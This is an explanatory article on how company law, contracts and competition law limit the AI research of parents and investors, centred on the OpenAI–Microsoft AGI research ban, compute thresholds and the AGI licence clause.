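# How Corporate Structures Constrain the AI Activities of Parents and Investors

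## What a subsidiary's mandate binds by default

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have unusual owners or charters. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Google acquired the London laboratory DeepMind after negotiating with its founders over safety. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a company whose directors must weigh a public benefit against profit. Each of these developers has a mandate, meaning the purpose and limits that its charter, its owner or a contract sets for it. The larger companies that own or invest in them, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, have AI ambitions of their own. Whether a developer's mandate also restrains those companies depends first on ordinary company law.

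Company law starts from separate legal personality, meaning that a company is a legal person distinct from its shareholders. It owns its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. English lawyers trace the rule to *Salomon v Salomon*, an 1897 House of Lords decision, and Bradshaw (2020), in *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad*, treats it as one of two cornerstones of company law. The other is limited liability, which means that if the company fails, its shareholders lose only what they put in. Delaware, the US state under whose law OpenAI and Anthropic are organized, also limits liability. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, stockholders are not liable for the corporation's debts unless the charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Most claims against parent companies rely on the exception for a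 shareholder's own conduct.

### Control, shares and contracts

A parent is a company or nonprofit that controls another company, called a subsidiary, usually through the right to appoint the subsidiary's board. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person controls both. An investor holds a stake of any size in a company without controlling it.

Control and shareholding usually go together, but they need not. A Delaware charter can give one class of shares many votes and another class none, so a shareholder can invest billions of dollars in a company without being able to remove a director. *Parent and Subsidiary Responsibilities and Oversight* (Fosheim, 2021) lists the powers over a subsidiary that parents commonly reserve: to approve changes to its articles and bylaws, to elect and remove its directors and officers, to approve its annual budget, and to adopt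 or amend its mission. The last power matters most for a safety mandate, because a parent that can amend the mission does not need to violate it.

Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a corporation promise its stockholders by contract that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. An investor can hold such a veto without being a parent, since the veto covers only the matters in the contract. The investor can also accept limits on its own conduct, because the section expressly lets a corporation bargain for a stockholder's agreement to refrain from something.

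### Nonprofit parents, public benefit corporations and capped profits

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to the people who run it. Its directors must use its resources for the purpose in its charter, and where that purpose is charitable, the state attorney general can enforce that duty. A nonprofit may still own a business, because Delaware lets a corporation hold and vote shares in another corporation. A nonprofit parent therefore has a mandate of its own. If it opened a second laboratory, it would have to serve its charitable purpose there too, but that duty would come from its own charter and would exist even if the first laboratory did not.

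A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit in the charter. This duty is loose, because a director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the outsiders who stand to benefit, and only stockholders above a minimum stake may sue over how the board balances these interests. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted the benefit.

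No statute defines the capped-profit company. OpenAI devised the form in 2019 and kept it until its recapitalization in October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. Investors accepted a ceiling on their returns, with any excess to go to the nonprofit. The cap did not restrict what investors did with their own engineers.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who invests without control | Whom its mandate binds by default |
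|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Microsoft and others | The PBC and its directors; the Foundation has a separate charitable purpose |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, the parent of Google | Nobody outside the group | The laboratory's own management, within whatever Google allows |
| Anthropic | Its board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | Amazon, Google and others | Anthropic and its directors |

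Google appears in two rows because it owns DeepMind but is only an investor in Anthropic. It also builds its own Gemini models. Buying Anthropic shares did not oblige Google to run Gemini by Anthropic's charter. Under the same legal rule, a subsidiary's mandate does not bind its parent by default, though this is less intuitive.

### The default rule and the reasons for it

A purpose clause binds the company whose charter contains it, which in practice means its directors. It does not bind the parent or the investors, who may do the same research elsewhere unless they have agreed not to.

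A Delaware charter must state the company's business or purposes, but it may simply say that the company will engage in any lawful activity. Everything lawful is then within the company's purposes except for "express limitations, if any", and a safety mandate in the charter is one of those limitations. If the company oversteps the mandate, the act is still valid, but section 124 of the Delaware Code leaves three remedies: a stockholder may ask a court to stop the company, the company may claim damages from the officers or directors responsible, and the attorney general may seek an injunction or dissolution. These actions are all against the company or its officers and directors, and the section provides none against a shareholder for what it does with its own money.

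PBC status does not change this. The duty to balance falls on the PBC's own board, and the subchapter's last section leaves the law for other corporations unchanged. An ordinary corporation that owns a PBC therefore remains an ordinary corporation, and it keeps the general power to set up other companies "of any type or kind".

The separation also has a policy reason. *Domination of a Subsidiary* (1999) cites the legal scholar Phillip Blumberg for the view that lawmakers chose limited liability to stimulate the economy by encouraging people to buy shares. Few people would buy shares if doing so made them responsible for the company's obligations. Similar reasoning applies to a company's purposes. If charters bound shareholders, a pension fund with shares in both a brewery and a temperance publisher could not obey both.

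The arrangement has a drawback, which critics have described mostly in connection with pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019) points out that if liability is truly limited, a parent will not pay clean-up costs beyond the value of its subsidiary's assets. Bradshaw says more harshly that the parent collects the rewards of a risky activity while someone else bears much of the harm. This is a fair worry about an AI laboratory, whose assets might cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident.

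### When a parent answers for its subsidiary

American law has two grounds for holding a parent company liable, and the US Supreme Court distinguished them in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, had been the parent of Ott Chemical, a Michigan manufacturer. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) recounts how the federal government and Michigan pursued CPC over pollution at Ott's plant. They relied on the Superfund statute, which makes the "operator" of a polluted site liable for cleaning it up. The trial court held CPC liable. According to Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?*, the court gave weight to CPC's selection of Ott's board, its appointment of CPC officials as Ott's officers, and a CPC official's leading role in shaping Ott's environmental policy. An appeals court reversed the decision.

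The US Supreme Court's first ruling concerned derivative liability, where the parent is liable for the subsidiary's wrong. A court can impose this liability only by piercing the corporate veil, which means disregarding the subsidiary's separate existence. Ownership and control are not enough. According to Reed Smith's (1998) summary of the opinion, the claimant must prove that the parent misused the corporate form for a wrongful purpose. English courts are stricter. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited piercing to cases where a person uses a company to deliberately evade an existing legal obligation.

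The second ruling concerned a parent's direct liability for its own actions. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, written by the firm that argued the case for Bestfoods, explains that the parent must have operated the facility, not just the subsidiary. A parent operates the subsidiary when it chooses directors, monitors performance or approves budgets. It operates the facility when it manages the work that causes the pollution or decides how the plant complies with environmental rules. Courts presume that a person who holds posts at both companies acts for the subsidiary when making the subsidiary's decisions. The justices were troubled by the role of CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, who held no post at Ott but had played "a conspicuous part" in handling the plant's toxic risks. They sent the case back for the trial court to examine what CPC's people had done.

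Both sides welcomed the *Bestfoods* decision. The winning firm described it as limiting parents' liability, while the Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998) presented it as confirmation that polluters pay. Later cases have mostly favoured the firm's reading. Cannon and Michaels found that courts generally treated the parent's conduct as normal oversight, though in one case, *Kayser-Roth*, the parent had to pay. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc* (Cetient's text), an Illinois case that borrowed the *Bestfoods* test, one judge calls direct liability "a very narrow exception" and says that setting general policies and supervising budgets will not trigger it.

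English law reaches a similar result through ordinary negligence law. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers alleged that the Nchanga copper mine had poisoned the water they drank and farmed with. The mine was owned by a Zambian company, Konkola Copper Mines, whose parent was the London-listed Vedanta Resources. Bradshaw notes that Vedanta had 19 employees of its own in a group of 82,000. The villagers sued both companies in England. Vedanta argued that the claim against it was a novel extension of negligence, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed.

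In Lord Briggs's reasoning, quoted in *Case Comment* (Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank, 2019), a parent has no duty by default to take control of its subsidiary's operations, even though owning a majority of the shares may enable it to. Whether it owes a duty of care depends on how far it actually took over, supervised or advised on the activity that did the harm. Vedanta had published group-wide environmental standards and claimed to have implemented them through training, monitoring and enforcement, which was enough for an arguable case. Lord Briggs also suggested that a parent may owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and then fails to.

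The court applied the same reasoning in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), about oil spills from pipelines that a Nigerian subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell operated. According to Freshfields' *Parent company liability* (2021), the claimants argued that Shell had jointly managed the activity, issued defective group policies, taken active steps to enforce its policies, and held itself out as supervising the subsidiary. The court found a real issue to try on joint management and on enforcement. Among the facts it considered were Shell's detailed mandatory standards, its checks on compliance, and a pay scheme that tied executives' rewards to the subsidiary's performance on sustainable development. It also corrected the lower court's emphasis on control. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* (2021), the issue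 is how far the parent took over or shared the management of the activity, and control of the subsidiary may or may not be evidence of that.

Neither judgment found that a parent owed a duty of care. The UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019) describes the case as a procedural appeal about jurisdiction, and *Okpabi* was one too. The Zambian claims ended in a settlement with more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on the case. The Nigerian litigation is still running, and Solicitors Journal's *Alame v Shell* (2026) reports that the trial is due in 2027. A parent did lose on this point in the earlier *Chandler v Cape* (2012), which Sheehan's *Developments in parent company liability* (2019) places in the same line of cases. The Court of Appeal held that the parent owed a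 duty of care to an employee of its subsidiary who had developed asbestosis.

All of these cases are about compensation for harm. A villager with poisoned water may be able to sue the parent, but no one can use *Vedanta* to make a parent adopt its subsidiary's purposes. Bradshaw fears that companies will respond to the cases by publishing and supervising less, since published standards exposed Vedanta to suit. By the same logic, a technology company that writes and enforces a safety policy for all its AI laboratories takes on a legal risk that a more distant owner avoids.

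### Corporate opportunities

An older rule, the corporate opportunity doctrine, does limit competition from within. It bars directors and officers from taking for themselves business opportunities that belong to the company. In the leading Delaware case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Charles Guth, the president of a confectionery company, had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself, and the court made him hand it over. For the doctrine to apply, the company must be financially able to take up the opportunity, the opportunity must be in its line of business, the company must have an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and taking it must set the director's interests against the company's.

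Controlling shareholders also owe duties of this kind, but the doctrine has been of little use against parents that expand through other subsidiaries. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a minority shareholder in Sinclair's Venezuelan subsidiary complained that Sinclair had confined the company to Venezuela while developing oil fields elsewhere through other subsidiaries. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the complaint because none of those opportunities had come to the Venezuelan company.

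An investor without control generally owes the company no such duty, but the people it places on the board can face conflicts. A venture fund's partner may sit on the boards of two rival start-ups, and a technology company's executive may join the board of a laboratory that competes with her employer. If she hears of a promising acquisition, it may be unclear which company is entitled to it. Section 122(17) lets a corporation settle the matter in advance by renouncing, in its charter or by a board decision, any interest in specified opportunities or classes of opportunity that come to it or to its officers, directors or stockholders. A laboratory that renounces all opportunities in AI research that reach an investor's representative has freed that investor to compete, as far as this doctrine goes. The section covers only opportunities, so it does not permit the representative to share the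 laboratory's confidential plans with the investor's engineers.

### A second laboratory next door

Suppose Calder, an industrial group, owns all the shares of Lantern, an AI laboratory organized as a Delaware PBC. Lantern's charter sets a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of calculations used to train a model, which Lantern may not exceed until outside testers approve. Without waiting for that approval, Calder sets up a second company, Forge, whose charter permits any lawful business, and Forge starts training a model far above the threshold.

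Lantern's charter does not prevent this, because Lantern has not trained anything. Its directors can refuse to lend Forge their researchers or models, and their duty to balance competing interests gives them a defensible reason to refuse. But Calder appoints those directors and can replace them. It can also have the threshold removed from the charter, though it has little need to while Forge is running.

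Veil piercing does not help either, because a court would need to find misuse of the corporate form, and putting a risky venture into a separate company is an ordinary use of it. A court might decide differently if Calder itself had promised someone, such as the founders who sold it Lantern, not to train such models. Calder would then be using Forge to escape its own obligation, which is close to the evasion that *Prest* describes.

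Direct liability and the duty of care become relevant only if Forge's model hurts someone. If Calder's own head of safety had decided how Forge trained and tested the model, the injured people would have a case against Calder on the reasoning of *Bestfoods* or *Vedanta*, provided that courts extended it from mines and chemical plants to software. They would have a further argument if Calder had advertised Lantern's safety standards as those of the whole group. The prospect of such a suit might make Calder more careful, but it would not give anyone grounds to close Forge when it opened.

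The last possible constraint is the corporate opportunity doctrine. While Calder owns all of Lantern, no other shareholder exists to complain, and Delaware courts expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to manage it for the parent's benefit. If Calder sells 30% of Lantern to outsiders, they can sue on Lantern's behalf if a supplier offers Lantern a scarce block of computing capacity and a director who sits on both boards steers it to Forge. The claim protects Lantern's business and has little to do with its caution, since the remedy would be to give Lantern the capacity or the profit from it. The mandate may even weaken the claim, because Calder can argue that Lantern's charter barred it from training above the threshold, so the opportunity was never one it could have taken. If Lantern has signed a waiver under section 122(17) that covers such offers, the outside shareholders probably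 have no such claim.

A well-drafted promise from Calder would work where these rules fail. It would have to cover Calder's affiliates, or Calder could point out that Forge, a separate legal person, had signed nothing. Someone independent of Calder would also have to be able to enforce it. A promise made only to Lantern would offer little protection, because Calder chooses the people who would decide whether Lantern sues.

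## The contract that kept Microsoft from building its own AGI

A contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter itself did not bind Microsoft, which was an investor without control of OpenAI. The contract is the only known case of a developer contractually limiting an investor's own AI research. The ban was to run until 2030, but the two companies lifted it in October 2025.

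### What Microsoft had promised

The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. News of the research ban came out only in June 2025, when the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* relayed the report while the companies were arguing over OpenAI's plan to restructure.

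Microsoft commented on the record only after the ban had ended. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its new consumer AI unit. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article that includes an interview with him, reports that the deal had barred Microsoft from its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. The description of the terms is the reporters' own, but they quote Suleyman as saying, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." According to Inc. Russia (2026), he said at a Microsoft conference in June 2026 that the company had gained formal freedom under the OpenAI contract about six months earlier to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

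Accounts of the ban's scope differ. Goldman and Kahn describe a bar on all AGI research by Microsoft. Mint's *Microsoft is on a new AI journey after reworked OpenAI deal* describes an agreement that OpenAI would run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and Microsoft would not compete with OpenAI to build superintelligence. Ticong's (2025) *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on building AGI with OpenAI's research, which would have left Microsoft free to try without it.

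The contract itself should settle the point. The 36-page 2019 agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a notice on techyes.pages.dev, quotes only its definition of AGI. Even the full 2019 text might not show what restricted Microsoft in 2025, because the companies added terms on AGI in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

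The broader version is more likely. When the companies rewrote the deal, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". If the old terms had restricted only the use of OpenAI's technology, Microsoft could have done so all along. A cap on every model Microsoft trained would also make little sense if the ban covered only OpenAI's technology. The difference may have mattered less in practice, though, because Microsoft had a licence to most of what OpenAI made, and Microsoft's engineers were using it. The Decoder reports that Suleyman's team tried to replicate OpenAI's models, and that he complained OpenAI was withholding techniques it owed Microsoft under the contract.

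Microsoft could evidently still build language models under the ban, provided they stayed below the cap. In August 2025, with the restriction still in force, the company released its own model, MAI-1-preview. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft had trained it on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model. MAI-1-preview ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025).

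### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold caps the floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them. Engineers therefore estimate:

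training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The real cap is not public, but suppose it were 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well under the cap. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds it. The developer could keep the larger model under the cap by stopping at 33 trillion tokens, because the cap applies to the product of model size and training data.

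Goldman and Kahn wrote that the contract measured the limit in calculations per second, but that unit measures hardware speed, whereas a cap on training compute limits the total number of calculations (FLOP). If each of the 15,000 chips behind MAI-1-preview sustained 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, about 40% of its rated maximum, together they would need more than six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take about a month. A cap on the total would treat both runs alike, while a cap on speed could stop the larger cluster and let the smaller one run for years.

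A fixed threshold also constrains developers less as training methods improve, and Microsoft's later work illustrates how quickly. In October 2026 the company announced that it had finished the main training run of MAI-Base-2. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the run used 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip sustained 10^15 calculations per second, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the illustrative cap. Microsoft puts the model's training efficiency at 4 to 12 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a leading Chinese open model. A developer with DeepSeek's efficiency would then need between 2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP for the same result, so the cap would prevent it from training a model as capable as the one Microsoft could train.

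The design of MAI-Base-2 shows why a contract has to specify what it counts. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for any one token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula for training compute. The model would therefore count as 35 times larger under a limit on total parameters than under a limit on training compute.

Distillation also weakens a cap. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so the new model acquires some of the older one's ability with much less compute. Unless the contract adds the older model's compute to the total, the new model stays under the cap. This would have been an obvious route for a company in Microsoft's position, with licensed access to OpenAI's best models.

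Developers also keep improving a model after its main training run, as Microsoft was still doing with MAI-Base-2 when it made the announcement. The company also sells a method for tuning models to a customer's tasks. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports an internal Microsoft test in which a small model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently. A threshold that counts only the main training run excludes these gains, as well as the ability a finished model gains when its operator lets it reason for longer before answering. A contract can count later training too, but someone must then keep a running total for every version of every model, and the other party needs access to the records.

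### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms as part of OpenAI's recapitalization. The terms left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27% and, according to OpenAI's announcement, the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with others. But if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the resulting models are still subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI gave no figure for the thresholds but described them as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

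The agreement therefore no longer restricted Microsoft's research in general, only its use of OpenAI's intellectual property. If Microsoft trained two models above the threshold, one with OpenAI's confidential methods and the other from public research, only the first would break the agreement. Since the thresholds were well above existing models, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's methods to build larger models before reaching the limit.

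It could be difficult to tell whether a Microsoft model uses OpenAI's property. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the new deal still required OpenAI to share many of its research techniques, which showed Microsoft how OpenAI trained its models. An engineer who has studied a confidential method will still know it when she moves to a Microsoft project. OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether her new model used its property, or how OpenAI would learn of the model. Microsoft has publicly stressed that it keeps its own projects separate. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Microsoft trained its first reasoning model from scratch on licensed data, without refining it on the output of OpenAI's models or anyone else's. HotHardware links this approach to customers' compliance rules, but it would also help Microsoft argue that no threshold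 applies.

It is unclear whether the thresholds still exist. OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the October terms stood. Two months later they revised the contract again, and Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that Microsoft was giving up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models. The new terms quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) cover Microsoft's licence and the payments between the companies, but don't mention compute.

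The April revision makes it unclear whether the thresholds still apply. They were to last until OpenAI declared AGI. The new payment terms run regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison reads them as ending the arrangements built around that declaration. If he is right, the companies may have dropped the thresholds too, or they may have kept them with no event to end them, in which case the thresholds would last as long as the licence.

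### What Microsoft has built since

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI published the new terms. He said its aim was "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Karén Simonyan, who had joined Microsoft with Suleyman from the start-up Inflection, became chief scientist. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to get fully onto this path. He also said the company benefited from being able to pursue its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI.

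With the ban gone, the team ran into a shortage of chips. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure's sales could have beaten expectations if the company had not reserved data centre capacity for its own services and research. The share price fell 10% the next day. In early April Suleyman released several new models and called them "mid-class", below the best of the competition. According to Mint, he blamed a shortage of computing power within Microsoft and expected it to ease during the year. A company that rents out the machines its researchers need loses sales when it reserves them for research, which restrains that research even without a contract with a laboratory.

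Progress was quick after that. In June 2026 Microsoft presented seven of its own models, led by the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Based on the published benchmarks, The Decoder judged MAI-Thinking-1 roughly level with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Inc. Russia reports that Suleyman said Microsoft could create AGI by itself and would build all its frontier models in-house by 2030. The research ban would have expired that same year.

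Stan reported in July that Microsoft was routing some features to its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's (*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, 2026). In August, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in an interview with Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). MAI-Base-2 followed in October. Microsoft reported that it beat every open-weight model in the company's internal tests of coding, science and mathematics (Exame, *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta*, 2026). Ehsan adds that Suleyman reportedly told staff it also beat the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using about a quarter of the computing resources. Microsoft had not yet published benchmarks, and the comparison with OpenAI rests on private tests of how well each model predicts patterns.

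In less than fourteen months, Microsoft went from a model ranked 13th to one that its own AI chief placed above a recent OpenAI system. The ban very probably held Microsoft back. Suleyman regarded it as a serious limitation, and the company started a frontier programme almost as soon as it could. But the ban does not explain all of the earlier delay, since Microsoft also lacked chips and had only begun to assemble a large research staff in 2024.

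### A safety device or protection from a rival

The ban can be read as a safety measure. The original deal let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access to the technology once AGI arrived, and The Decoder describes the purpose as keeping a world-changing technology out of the sole control of one profit-driven company. The cut-off would have achieved little if Microsoft had built its own AGI. On this view, the research ban kept Microsoft from getting around the cut-off, and the compute cap set a measurable limit that didn't require agreement on what AGI was.

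The ban is a poor safety measure in other respects. None of its reported terms required Microsoft to test a model or to slow down if tests went badly. It was set to end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had learned to control such systems. It left OpenAI free to train models of any size with Microsoft's money and machines, and it did not bind Google, Meta or xAI. The ban therefore probably had little effect on the world's most advanced models, because it kept Microsoft from competing while Microsoft helped to fund OpenAI.

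Commercial protection explains the terms better. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres in which OpenAI trained its models, so few companies could have copied OpenAI more easily. OpenAI had good reason to ask Microsoft to promise not to use that position to overtake it. Microsoft got a leading laboratory's work without having to build one. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, later testified in the Musk case that Microsoft had taken a risk with its research as well as its money by outsourcing this work, according to California Insider.

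The way the ban ended also suggests that its purpose was commercial. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and The Decoder reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was using that consent as leverage. By October, Microsoft was free to pursue AGI and OpenAI had its recapitalization, though neither company had announced that frontier research at Microsoft had become safer.

OpenAI held the right to enforce the ban, and that matters more than the original motive for it. Even if OpenAI's founders asked for the ban out of concern for safety, the company could release Microsoft whenever it wanted something else more, and the public had no say.

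### How competition law treats promises not to do research

Competition law limits such promises. When two potential competitors agree that one will stay out of a market, they come close to doing what the law exists to prevent. How the law treats the promise depends mainly on whether it supports a legitimate joint project.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement between rivals to divide a market without asking whether it did any harm. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies that sold bar exam courses had agreed that one would withdraw from Georgia and the other would stay out of the rest of the country. The company that withdrew licensed its materials to the other and took a share of the Georgia revenue. The Supreme Court held the agreement illegal on its face. The Microsoft deal also included a licence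 and a revenue share, but these do not make a promise not to compete lawful.

Courts are more lenient towards an ancillary restraint, a restriction that serves a larger lawful agreement and is no broader than reasonably necessary for it. They judge such a restraint under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. The ancillary restraints doctrine goes back to *Addyston Pipe* (1898), in which Judge William Howard Taft gave the example of business partners who promise not to compete with their own partnership. Such a promise encourages each partner to devote their full effort to the partnership.

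OpenAI could have fairly argued that the research ban was ancillary. It was sharing secrets with a much larger company and might have shared fewer without protection. The narrow version of the ban fits this argument well because it restricts only the use of what OpenAI supplied. The broad version is harder to defend, since a Microsoft team working from public research takes nothing from OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that only a complete ban would protect it, because it had no practical way to detect misuse inside Microsoft. A court would then ask whether a milder restriction, such as separate research teams, would have worked. The October 2025 terms would weaken OpenAI's case, because the same partnership continued under a narrower restriction.

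Congress made a similar distinction for research ventures. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason. That protection does not cover restrictions on a party's other research, unless they are reasonably required to prevent misuse of proprietary information. A restriction without that protection can still be lawful, but the parties cannot be certain that a court will consider their reasons for it.

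Safety is a weak justification for restricting competition under American antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. If OpenAI had defended the ban by arguing that a race to AGI is dangerous, it would have met the same objection. The commercial explanation is a better legal defence, though it makes the ban look less admirable.

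European law addresses promises about research more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm. Regulation 2023/1066 exempts classes of research and development agreements in advance, so companies need not prove the benefits of each agreement. It covers research that the parties do jointly and research that one party pays another to do. To qualify, parties that compete with each other must have a combined market share of no more than 25% when they sign.

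The regulation also lists "hardcore" restrictions, and an agreement that contains one loses the exemption entirely. One is a limit on a party's freedom to do research, alone or with others, in a field unconnected to the agreement. Another is a limit on research in the agreed field or a connected one after the joint or paid-for work has finished. The list does not include a ban on research in the agreed field while the work is still going on. Microsoft's promise not to pursue AGI might therefore have been acceptable while OpenAI was pursuing it with Microsoft's money. But if OpenAI had reached AGI in 2027 and finished the project, holding Microsoft to the ban until 2030 would have been a hardcore restriction.

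The Microsoft deal might not have qualified anyway. The regulation requires that all parties have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have lost its access once OpenAI achieved AGI, the project's goal. Without the exemption, the companies would have had to show that the ban was indispensable to achieving benefits that consumers shared. A developer that wants to keep AGI from an investor and also stop the investor from building its own would face the same difficulty in Europe today.

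## Licences that end when AGI is declared

The research ban kept Microsoft from building AGI itself, but it held a licence to use what OpenAI built. Under an exception to that licence, known as the AGI clause, Microsoft's rights to the technology would change or end once OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The companies rewrote the clause in 2023 and again in October 2025, and appear to have dropped it in April 2026, before OpenAI invoked it.

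### 2019: the board decides

The licence to Microsoft that OpenAI announced in 2019 covered only some "pre-AGI technologies". Under that wording, Microsoft would keep what it already had but would have no right to AGI or anything later. Willison describes a harsher clause, under which AGI would void all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The announcement fits the first reading better, because a model licensed before AGI would still be a pre-AGI technology afterwards.

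OpenAI said that its nonprofit's board would determine when the company had "attained AGI" (Fortune, 2024). The published test was the charter's definition of AGI. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI added only that it hoped AGI would see connections across disciplines that no human could, and would help with problems such as climate change and health care.

Microsoft had no vote on whether to declare AGI. If it thought the board had done so too early, it could sue and argue bad faith, as Windows Central notes. American contract law generally requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly and without cheating the other party. A judge would therefore look mainly at the board's reasons and evidence, and might never decide whether the system was AGI. OpenAI could withhold the new system during the case unless the judge ordered otherwise.

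Microsoft accepted these terms because the risk seemed remote. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. The licence ran to 2030 and could end early only if the board found that AGI had been achieved.

The clause also favoured Microsoft as long as the board made no finding. In his 2024 complaint, reprinted by HackerNoon, Elon Musk alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI and was keeping the technology closed for private gain. His evidence included a statement by Microsoft's own scientists that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could reasonably count as an early version of AGI. The same statement called that version "still incomplete", and Musk was a competitor as well as a plaintiff. But his complaint identified a real gap, because the contract gave outsiders no way to make the board decide.

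### 2023: a profit test

In 2023 the companies added a second threshold, which they called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes what The Information later found in documents OpenAI had given to investors. To meet this threshold, OpenAI's systems still had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and also had to generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion.

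This changed whom the clause protected. Microsoft was one of those early investors, and its returns were capped. Under the profit test, it would lose access to new technology only when OpenAI could pay those returns in full. A very capable system that earned little would not trigger the clause, even if it was dangerous.

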